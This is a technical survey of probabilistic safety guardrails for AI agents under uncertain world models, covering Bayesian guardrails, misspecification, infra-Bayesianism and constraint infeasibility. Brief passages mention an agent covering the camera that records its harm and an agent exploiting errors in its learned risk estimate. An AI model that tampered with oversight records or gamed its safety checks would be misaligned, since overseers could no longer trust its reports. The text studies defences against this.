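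For the cleaning robot, the harmful model of the new solvent has a prior weight of 1 percent. To be protected at δ = 5 percent if that model is true, the robot needs a cutoff below 0.0005. The model's weight is far above this, so the model stays in the set. The solvent's risk therefore counts as 100 percent, and the guardrail rejects the solvent. One undamaged floor would eliminate the model. If the harmful solvent damaged only half of all floors, five undamaged floors in a row would push the model below the cutoff. This evidence would have to come from floors cleaned by others, because the guardrail blocks the robot from using the solvent.

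### Why the true theory stays in the set

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, which rises when the data make the true theory look worse. It has five steps:

1. When an observation comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by the probability it gave that observation, and divides by the average probability that all the theories gave it. The inverse weight therefore changes by the opposite ratio, the average probability over the true one.
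2. Observations occur with the probabilities that the true theory gives them. In the expected value of that ratio, the true probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum of the average probabilities over the possible observations. That sum is at most 1, so the inverse weight never rises on average. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale.
3. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
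4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w.
5. If α is below δ × w, the true theory's weight then always exceeds α. The total weight it is compared with is at most 1, so the theory stays in the set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as its own.

To illustrate the second step, suppose two theories have equal weight. The true one gives a floor a 20 percent chance of damage, and the other gives it a 60 percent chance. The inverse of the true theory's weight starts at 2. It falls to 1.5 if the floor is undamaged, which has a probability of 80 percent, and rises to 4 if the floor is damaged. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as its starting value.

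*On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents Ville's inequality as a sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once instead of a single time. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling it when that happened, which would contradict the assumption about the price.

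Statisticians use the same argument to estimate unknown quantities from data that arrive one item at a time. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to the ratio of prior to posterior at the true value, and obtains sets that, with a chosen confidence, contain this value at every step.

The limit in the fourth step can't be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that differ only in their first prediction. The true theory gives some outcome a probability of δ, and the other gives it a probability of 1. If δ is 5 percent and the true theory's prior weight is 1 percent, the outcome occurs one time in twenty and lowers that weight to about 0.05 percent. The weight never recovers, because the two theories make the same predictions afterward.

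### How many theories stay

With 1,024 theories and a uniform prior, each theory has a weight of about 0.001. For δ = 5 percent, α must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a theory stays in the set at least until the data have cut its weight to less than a twentieth of its prior value.

The definition of the set also limits its size. Each theory in the set has at least a share α of the running total that includes it, so adding it multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the top theory has weight p₁ and the set has N members, their total weight is at least p₁/(1 − α)ᴺ⁻¹. The total can't exceed 1, so when α is small,

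N ≤ 1 + ln(1/p₁)/α, approximately.

| Posterior weight of the top theory | Most theories that can stay in the set |
|---|---|
| Up to about 95% | All 1,024 |
| 99% | 206 |
| 99.9% | 21 |
| 99.99% | 3 |

Even when one theory has 99 percent of the posterior, as many as 205 others may remain in the set, and any one of them can block an action. The actual number depends on how the remaining 1 percent is distributed. If it were spread evenly over the other 1,023 theories, each would have a weight of about 0.00001 and the set would contain only the top theory.

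The set is finite for any cutoff above zero, even with infinitely many theories, but it can be enormous. Cohen and colleagues mention a prior in which a theory's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior weight is around 10⁻³⁰, and α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³² at δ = 5 percent. With the top theory at 99 percent, the formula would then allow more than 10²⁹ theories in the set.

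The designer doesn't know the true theory's prior weight, because that would require knowing which theory is true. With a uniform prior this doesn't matter, since all the weights are the same. Otherwise the designer has to estimate the weight or decide how small a prior weight a theory can have and still be worth protecting against. Cohen and colleagues recommend a cutoff a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior weight, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight.

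One example uses about half a million models of a travel agent's restaurant choices and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, this cutoff corresponds to a δ of about 1 in 190 million. After 1,000 steps, the models still in the set gave one choice probabilities ranging from 11 to 44 percent, while the true probability was 22 percent. The 11 percent came from a model that the data had made about four million times less likely than the best one. In a guardrail, a model that unlikely could still determine whether an action goes ahead.

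More data won't always shrink the set, since some theories differ only about situations that haven't occurred. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that might tamper with the record of its own harm. Suppose the cleaning robot could cover the camera that inspects its floors. One theory defines harm as damage to the floor, and another defines it as damage that the camera records. While the camera works, the theories make identical predictions, so no observation can favor either. An agent that relied only on the second would predict no harm from covering the camera.

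The method's caution is useful here because the correct theory probably stays in the set if it has enough prior weight, and the guardrail evaluates an action using whichever theory predicts more harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an agent could avoid even the first instance of tampering if designers count tampering itself as harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the 10 arms has a known list of 10 features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features earn a point. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. It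 weights the theories equally at first and updates the weights after every reward.

The agent chooses arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards. An arm with an expected reward two points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps.

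Reward and safety conflict in this setup because arms with higher average rewards explode more often. The arm with the highest average explodes 50 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for an arm whose average is one point lower and 2.3 percent for one whose average is two points lower.

A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a rejection threshold. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds:

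- One uses the highest risk in the cautious set, with various values of α.
- One uses the rule for independent data, although these data are not independent, because the agent's earlier rewards affect its later choices.
- One uses the posterior average of the risk.
- One "cheats" by using the true theory, which shows how well a guardrail could do with perfect knowledge.

As α approaches 0, the cautious-set guardrail rejects almost every action. Because rewards vary randomly, they never completely rule out a theory, so in the limit all 1,024 stay in the set. Under one of them, every feature is worth a point and an average arm would give about 5 points. The best arm's true average is typically about 4, so most arms would probably explode under that theory. As α approaches 1, only the top theory is left and deaths become frequent. Raising α therefore moves the guardrail from a robust constraint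 over every theory to a constraint based on the nominal model alone.

With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms, whose true probability of explosion was 50 percent. It still overestimated the risk of many other actions, mostly less dangerous ones. An overall count of overestimates would therefore make the guardrail look more cautious about the most dangerous arms than it is.

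The posterior average did about as well as the cautious set with an intermediate α, which is a good result for a method that is much easier to compute. But the test favors the posterior average, because each episode's true list is drawn from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The cautious set's guarantee doesn't require this match. If α is small enough, it holds for any true theory, including one that the prior makes very unlikely. A test with a badly wrong prior would have shown whether this protection justifies using the cautious set.

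The theorem also may not cover the values of α that perform well. Each theory's prior weight here is about 0.001, so any α above that would require a δ greater than 1, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. A designer who chooses a larger α because it balances reward and deaths well is tuning the guardrail by experiment alone.

Even a valid guarantee limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a 10 percent probability of harm, the agent would die in about 93 percent of 25-step episodes. The threshold for each action therefore has to be much lower than the acceptable risk for the run. If the guardrail allows a risk of at most C per action, the probability of harm over n actions is at most nC + δ. To keep this bound at or below 10 percent over 25 actions with δ = 5 percent, C can be at most 0.2 percent.

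### Open problems

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. However large the dataset, some simple theories that fit it may predict harm from harmless actions. The proof ensures that the guardrail probably doesn't underestimate the risk, but it doesn't limit how much the guardrail may overestimate it, so rejecting every action would also satisfy the theorem. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

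Their other problems mostly concern computation, which the bandit avoided by being small enough for exact calculation:

- The agent needs the posterior over theories. They propose training a neural network to estimate it, so that most of the work is done before the agent has to act.
- The guardrail has to search for the most alarming plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action.
- A complete theory of the world would generally be too large to work with. People facing a risky decision imagine partial stories about what could go wrong, and a guardrail might do something similar, but this would need new bounds.
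- Someone has to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Labeling enough examples by hand is impractical.
- A learned estimate of the risk will contain errors, and the agent proposing the actions may have learned to exploit them.

Errors in the estimated posterior seem especially serious. The proof assumes exact posteriors, so it doesn't cover a neural network that wrongly gives the true theory a weight below the cutoff. An agent that searches for actions with high reward and low estimated risk will also tend to find actions whose risk is underestimated.

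MacDermott (2024), in a forum post with the same title as the paper, expected many readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the "Bayesian oracle". MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, agreed and described its aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio is more hopeful in his announcement, which the post reproduces. He argues that more computing power can bring a learned estimate closer to the exact posterior without extra data, so this kind of safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. But a more accurate posterior alone would not remove the overcaution, since the exact calculation in the bandit also rejected almost everything when α was close to 0. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) drops the worst case over plausible theories and instead uses the posterior's estimate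 of how much an action adds to the risk of harm compared with abstaining.

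## Whether the true world must be among the agent's models

Each of these approaches protects against harm only if the agent allows for the true world in some way. The strictest form of this requirement, which learning theorists call realizability, is that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. A Bayesian constraint needs positive prior weight on the true model or, if the models form a continuous range, on every neighborhood of it. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues also needs positive weight, along with a low enough plausibility cutoff. Robust and distributionally robust constraints need only a set that contains the truth.

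Including the true world in a set of models can be much easier than giving positive weight to an exact model of it. Suppose a designer claims only that the chance of a solvent damaging a floor is always between 0 and 10 percent. If the set of models that fit this claim is rectangular, it even includes worlds where the risk depends on the weather, the age of the floor or something nobody has thought of, as long as the risk never exceeds 10 percent.

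A learner often can't have an exact model of its environment. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that a learner can't use a perfect description of an environment more complex than itself, and the real world contains the learner. The presence of other learners adds to the difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Alice adopts one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false.

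### A hazard that every model omits

Suppose a solvent damages 0.1 percent of floors on dry days and 10 percent on humid days, and the robot cleans one floor in ten on a humid day. The overall rate of damage is 1.09 percent. Every model the robot considers has a single rate that applies on all days, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over that rate. If damage occurs at the true overall rate, its beliefs develop like this:

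| Floors cleaned | Estimated risk per floor | 95% interval | Posterior probability that the risk exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.9% to 1.3% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09% | 1.07% to 1.11% | practically 0 |

With a limit of 2 percent per floor, the robot becomes increasingly certain that the solvent is acceptable, even though the true risk on humid days is five times the limit. Sorting the robot's records by weather would reveal the pattern, but none of its models connects damage with humidity, so the robot can't learn the pattern by applying Bayes' rule.

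Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a general version of this result. For independent observations, and under some technical conditions, a posterior over models that exclude the truth settles near the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Here that is the model with a constant rate of 1.09 percent. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) explains that the posterior estimate of any quantity then converges to its value in that model. The posterior favors this model for its fit to the data as a whole, so the model's estimate of harm can still be inaccurate.

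Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally can't correct a wrong set of models. One remedy in the review is to raise the probability of the data under each model to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the robot's 10,000 floors would count as 1,000, and its interval would widen to between 0.6 and 2.0 percent, still far from 10 percent.

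An agent's posterior may not stay uncertain when the true world is missing from its models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner with two models that are equally far from the truth. For example, a coin may be fair while the only models are 40 and 60 percent heads. After 10,000 flips, there is a 94 percent chance that the posterior favors one of them by more than 20 to 1. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* reports a similar effect in a test on simulated brain wiring. When the researchers removed the model that had generated the data, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the others. The rejected models were almost all among those farthest from the truth, so the rejections were still informative.

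A wrong model can also give correct estimates of the quantities that matter. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the correct curve through the data. The robot likewise predicts the total number of damaged floors correctly over a long period, but it makes mistakes when deciding which days to work.

Worst-case methods offer no protection if they start from the same models. After 10,000 floors, a confidence interval for a constant rate would not come near 10 percent, and neither would the estimates from the theories left in a cautious set. Even the guardrail's highest estimate would come from a theory that ignores humidity.

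### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address this problem. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members.

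In an example by Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent watches a sequence of bits that is too complex to predict in full. It may still learn that every other bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis contains every distribution with that property, and the true distribution only has to be one of them.

The agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. If K is the set and f is the reward, the lower expectation of f is

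min over P in K of E_P[f],

where E_P[f] is the average of f under the distribution P. To apply this to safety, let f be 1 if no harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The worst-case probability of harm is then 1 minus the lower expectation.

The robot could use the hypothesis that the risk is at most 0.2 percent on dry days and can take any value on humid days. The lower expectation of a sound floor is then 99.8 percent on dry days and 0 on humid days, so the robot works only on dry days. The true solvent fits this hypothesis, even though the robot has no information about how the solvent behaves in humid weather.

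For a single hypothesis, this is the same calculation as in a distributionally robust constraint. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to learn which of many partial hypotheses is true. In the "robust bandits" of Kosoy and Pathak, the agent chooses an option in each round, and an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The agent's regret over T rounds is

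T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest average reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. An agent that misses a regularity outside the hypothesis incurs no regret for it.

Kosoy and Pathak prove that for a class of problems with linear structure, an efficient algorithm keeps regret to about √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. The class of hypotheses must still contain a true one, which is a weaker form of realizability. The guarantee also covers only reward. A simpler algorithm in the same paper prioritizes options about which it has no usable information, which would be dangerous if one mistake could do irreversible harm.

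### Weighted mixtures and unions

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses, called classical and Knightian mixtures. A classical mixture is a weighted average of the hypotheses. A Knightian mixture is their unweighted union, and the worst member of that union determines the result.

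Suppose the risk of an action is between 0 and 2 percent under one hypothesis and between 1 and 10 percent under another. If the hypotheses have weights of 90 and 10 percent, the worst-case risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent for the mixture and 10 percent for the union. A limit of 5 percent would therefore allow the action under the mixture but not under the union. If each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the mixture gives the Bayesian average and the union gives a robust constraint.

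Learning from observations takes more care than in the Bayesian case. In another example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no weights to the two environments.

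Before the flip, always saying "tails" guarantees an average reward of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent considers only the rewards still available, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update therefore retains the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding it restores the original comparison of 0.5 against 0.25, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

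### The 2026 experiment

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contained a single distribution, as the theory predicts. They then tested it with wider sets in three environments.

In the first, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of a reward every round, to between 30 and 70 percent for the first arm and between 40 and 80 percent for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. The Bayesian agents' priors put all their weight on one corner of the permitted range. Such a prior can lead an agent to choose the first arm, which guarantees only 0.3. The comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior would also favor the second arm.

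The second environment was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box containing $1. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It correctly took only the closed box whenever the accuracy was above 55 percent.

The third, a "trap bandit", is the most relevant to safety. One arm gives a reward of 1 with 70 percent probability and the other with 30 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the union of the safe and risky worlds and used an ordinary prior for which arm was better. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability of either 99 or 1 percent. They either chose the arm with the higher expected reward ("greedy") or used posterior sampling.

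| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky worlds | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
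| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, this caution made its median regret about a hundred times as high. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap causes a loss of 1,000 on 1 percent of pulls. In such runs, a regret of 40 would mean choosing the worse arm in every round.

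However, the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent's hypotheses omit a hazard. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior gave risky worlds a weight of 1 percent, so the truth was among their hypotheses. On the figures above, the better arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q, where q is the weight of risky worlds. This falls below the other arm's 0.3 once q exceeds 4 percent, so a Bayesian agent that kept q above that level would have avoided the trap too. And if the designers had left risky worlds out of the infra-Bayesian agent's set, it would have had no reason to avoid the better arm.

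The problems were also very simple, with few possible outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. They were stateless, meaning that an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. The agent lost 1,000 points in a catastrophe but could continue afterward. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, whereas Kosoy and Pathak's grow with √T. None of the tests imposed a limit on the probability of harm.

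### A broader prior or a catch-all

A Bayesian can answer that the robot needed more models, and that a tiny but nonzero prior weight on the correct one is often enough. Suppose the robot's prior had given a probability of one in a million to a model with the correct rates for dry and humid days. On average, the evidence would have raised this model to even odds with the best constant-rate model after about 675 floors.

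This reply works only for hazards that someone has thought of or that a flexible family of models happens to include. In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard denied that we can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data (*G.A. Barnard*, 2015). Another statistician, Dennis Lindley, proposed reserving a small probability for unlisted hypotheses and calculating as usual with the rest. Barnard replied that the reserved probability could be "anything up to 1" (reprinted in *G.A. Barnard*, 2014).

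Philosophers call the reserved hypothesis a catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, developed the idea into "open-minded Bayesianism". When someone proposes a new theory, it takes part of the catch-all's probability, and the older theories keep their weights relative to one another. For example, if the robot's designer learned about humidity, they could add a new model this way without changing the relative weights of the constant rates.

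*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that the scheme loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

For a safety constraint, the larger difficulty is that a catch-all stands for everything nobody has imagined, so it makes no definite predictions and nobody can say how likely harm is under it. If the designer assumes that harm is certain under the catch-all, its entire weight counts as risk for every action, but if harm is assumed to be no likelier than under the known models, the catch-all gives no extra protection. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all by sets of probability assignments, so this Bayesian reply uses much the same device as infra-Bayesianism.

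### Choosing the set

Infra-Bayesians don't assign weights to the distributions within a hypothesis, but someone still has to decide which distributions to include. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set of distributions from several training datasets instead of one, so that it reflects how much conditions vary. For the robot, these datasets could be records from different buildings. If all the buildings were in a dry climate, the set might still leave out the risk on humid days.

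The robot's partial hypothesis did well earlier because it allowed any risk on humid days and almost none on dry ones. A designer could write it only after suspecting that humidity mattered. A designer who didn't suspect this would need a set that allows for a higher risk on every floor.

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) offers a general way to do this. The agent takes the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler ball around each of its models, with a radius that expresses its "fear of model misspecification". If the radius is large enough, the agent doesn't underestimate the risk in the long run, even when all its models are wrong. For the robot, a ball around the learned rate of 1.09 percent needs a radius of about 0.14 to include the humid-day risk of 10 percent. But the robot's models don't distinguish between humid and dry days, so the worst-case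 risk becomes 10 percent on dry days too. With a limit of 2 percent, the robot would never use the solvent, although the true risk on nine floors out of ten is 0.1 percent.

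## Why every policy can appear infeasible

For the cleaning robot, a set wide enough to cover humid days ruled out work on dry days too. A wider set can rule out every policy, including doing nothing. This can happen even when most of the policies are safe, because a policy fails the constraint whenever the agent can't exclude a risk above the limit.

### Three kinds of infeasibility

In the most severe case, no policy satisfies the safety constraint. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) describes a simulated robot that moves among tiny obstacles, which fill 80 percent of a rectangular area. The robot's location is uncertain, so its planner tracks 500 possible positions. If the robot stands still, any of these positions that are inside an obstacle stay there. The planner eventually rejected every action as unsafe, with standing still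 the last to be rejected. Another version of the planner discards any position in which the robot would already have collided, so standing still counts as safe again. This version required only an 80 percent probability of safety at each step, and the robot still collided in 18 of 50 trials.

When no policy passes, the constraint also gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical driving policy trained against the worst road conditions in a set. If the set contains a snowstorm in which a fast car is certain to skid, every policy has the same worst case. The policy learns nothing from training on that storm, and it never learns to drive in good weather either.

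In a milder case, only the null action satisfies the safety constraint. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes worst-case reasoning as a known cause in dense crowds, where the planner may find no acceptable way forward. A Caltech profile of Peter Trautman, who studied the problem there as a graduate student, notes that a robot waiting for gaps in traffic may never move.

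Whether a robot that stands still satisfies the safety constraint depends on the definition of harm. Under passive safety, a collision counts against the robot only if the robot was moving, so a stationary robot always passes. A stricter standard also forbids the robot from stopping where others can't avoid hitting it.

In the third case, some active policies satisfy the constraint but are useless. The method in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) makes a robot turn early to avoid places where pedestrians will probably be. The robot had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7 to 59 percent as the crowd grew denser. A comparison method in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* sent a simulated vacuum cleaner as far as possible from a forbidden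 zone. In 70 trials, the vacuum cleaner never entered the zone but also never reached its goal.

### How much doubt a risk limit can absorb

Even slight doubt about the model can make every policy fail the constraint. Suppose a designer thinks the nominal model is nearly right, but allows a share r of the probability to move to any outcome, as in a total variation ball. In the worst case, all of it moves to harmful outcomes and adds r to the policy's nominal risk. Even a policy with no nominal risk then has a worst-case risk of r, so no policy passes if r exceeds the allowed risk ε.

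This explains why total variation distance performed so badly when Heinlein and colleagues looked for the smallest ball that covered 25 normal distributions. The ball had a radius of 0.24, so any policy with a nominal risk above zero has a worst-case risk above 24 percent. The limit in their comparison was 1 percent.

A Bayesian average has a similar threshold. If a catch-all hypothesis for unimagined dangers has a weight of w, and the designer assumes that harm is certain under it, no policy passes once w exceeds the risk limit ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 percent, a weight of 1 percent rules out every policy. Safe experience may not reduce the weight, because some of those dangers may not have had a chance to appear.

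A Wasserstein ball offers more protection, because moving probability to a distant harm uses more of the radius θ. But if no two outcomes are more than D apart, moving a share θ/D of the probability anywhere uses at most θ. A policy with some unsafe outcome therefore has a worst-case risk of at least θ/D and fails once θ exceeds εD. The exact test from Chen and colleagues gives the same threshold, because it requires an average distance from harm of θ/ε, and that distance can't exceed D.

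Suppose a drone's possible clearances from an obstacle range from 0 to 10 meters. Every policy that could hit the obstacle fails once the radius exceeds 10 centimeters if the risk limit is 1 percent, or 1 centimeter if the limit is 0.1 percent.

The threshold also implies a minimum amount of data. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a study of electricity grids, gives one formula for a radius that should cover the true distribution with confidence β after N samples:

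θ = D√((2/N) ln(1/(1 − β))).

If this radius must be at most εD, then D cancels and N must be at least 2 ln(1/(1 − β))/ε². At 95 percent confidence, that is about 60,000 samples for a risk limit of 1 percent and 6 million for 0.1 percent. With fewer samples, every policy that could possibly cause harm fails the constraint over the ball, even if none of the samples show harm.

The grid study found this formula "overly conservative" and replaced D√2 with another constant, C. If C were a tenth of D, the 60,000 samples would fall to about 300. The number would still grow a hundredfold each time the designer cut the permitted risk by a factor of ten.

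### How small doubts add up

A limit on the whole run is harder to meet, because small uncertainties about each step add up. Suppose the designer can't rule out an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, whatever the agent does. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case probability of harm is then at least 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Over 10,000 steps, it is at least 63 percent.

If the null action doesn't carry this extra risk, the agent can satisfy the constraint by stopping. With a limit of 1 percent and no other risks, it can work for 100 steps and then must stop for good. A robot with 1,000 floors to clean, at one floor per step, would leave 900 of them dirty.

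The next table gives the most uncertainty about the world model that a constraint can tolerate before it rejects every policy that could cause harm. The figures are all simple arithmetic, except for the Wasserstein radius formula.

| Permitted risk (ε) | Share of probability free to move | Wasserstein radius, outcomes at most 10 m apart | Samples needed for that radius, 95% confidence | Extra risk per step, over 1,000 steps |
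|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 cm | 60,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 cm | 6 million | 1 in a million |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.01 mm | 6 trillion | 1 in a billion |

### Learning a whole model or a single risk

Data can reduce these doubts, but the amount needed depends on what the agent tries to learn. Suppose the environment has 100 states, and the agent wants to know an action's entire next-state distribution to within 0.001 in total variation distance. The Hoeffding bound that Petrik and Russel use for comparison limits the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. For one state and action at 95 percent confidence, the bound therefore requires

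n = 2 ln(2¹⁰⁰/0.05)/0.002² ≈ 36 million visits.

With ten actions in each state, there are 1,000 combinations of state and action. Covering all of them at once takes about 40 million visits to each, or 40 billion in total.

By contrast, the roughly 3,000 harm-free trials calculated earlier are enough to show that one action's probability of harm is at most 0.001. The general bound's 36 million visits are about 12,000 times as many. A factor of about 500 arises because the general bound requires visits in proportion to the inverse square of the margin, while a record without any harm requires them only in proportion to its inverse. The remaining factor of about 24 arises because the general bound covers every possible division of the 100 next states into harmful and harmless ones, while a safety constraint requires only one.

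The gap widens over long runs. If the limit is 0.1 percent for a run of 1,000 steps, the margin at each step must be about one in a million, and the 36 million visits become 36 trillion. Testing one fixed policy for 3,000 complete runs without harm would take only 3 million steps, but the agent would have to complete those runs before anyone had shown they were safe.

### States and actions without data

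If the agent has never tried an action in some state, it has no data to rule out any outcome. Without other knowledge, its uncertainty set contains every distribution over next states, including one that leads straight to harm, so the worst-case risk of taking that action is 100 percent.

An agent could eventually try everything in a small, closed world. But a robot that describes each floor by 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible states, and seeing each one once, at one per second, would take 34 years.

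Keeping the agent to familiar states and actions may not help, because a familiar action can still lead to a new state. If 3,000 uses of an action have never led to a new state, the data are still compatible with a 0.1 percent chance that the next use will. When every new state might be fatal, this counts as a 0.1 percent risk of harm at each step, which grows to 63 percent over 1,000 steps.

An agent in an open-ended world keeps meeting new states, so the true chance of meeting one may be much higher. If one step in 50 brings a new situation, and each new situation might be fatal, the worst-case risk is 2 percent per step and about 87 percent over 100 steps. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail had a similar problem in the exploding bandit, where it rejected almost every action as its plausibility cutoff approached zero.

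### When harm is out of reach

These calculations depend on four assumptions, none of which has to be true: harm is reachable from every state, the set also covers the null action, the worst case can occur independently at every step, and ε is fixed.

Designers often know that some transitions are impossible. Suppose a robot on a grid of 100 cells can only stay in its cell or move to one of the four neighboring ones at each step. With 5 possible next states instead of 100, the 36 million visits fall to about 3 million. The robot also can't hit an obstacle in one step unless it is next to one. On every other step, no probability can shift to a harmful outcome, so those steps add no extra risk.

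Smoothness, meaning that similar situations carry similar risks, limits how high the risk can be in states the agent hasn't visited. Suppose tests have shown that a solvent damages at most 0.1 percent of floors at 20 °C, and the designer knows that this risk changes by at most 0.05 percentage points per degree. At 24 °C, where nobody has tried the solvent, the risk is at most 0.3 percent. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the robot can work from 12 to 28 °C. Without the smoothness assumption, the worst-case risk at 21 °C would be 100 percent.

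Such knowledge is only as reliable as its source. If the solvent catches fire at 26 °C, the smoothness assumption is false, and the robot will confidently approve a dangerous action. When a designer adds structure to make the constraint feasible, the guarantee can fail because that structure is wrong. The robot's assumption of a single damage rate for all weather carried the same risk.

### Doubts about doing nothing

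If the set leaves the null action's effects uncertain, the agent may have no policy that satisfies the safety constraint. In the obstacle simulation, this happened because of how the planner handled uncertainty about its position. In other cases, doubt about the null action is justified. For example, a drone falls if it switches off its motors.

The designer may have separate evidence about what happens when the agent stops. If a cleaning robot can't spill solvent with its power off, the designer can treat the effects of the null action as known and keep the uncertainty for everything else. At least one policy then meets the constraint. A baseline policy known in advance to meet the constraint can also ensure this, while letting the robot do some useful work.

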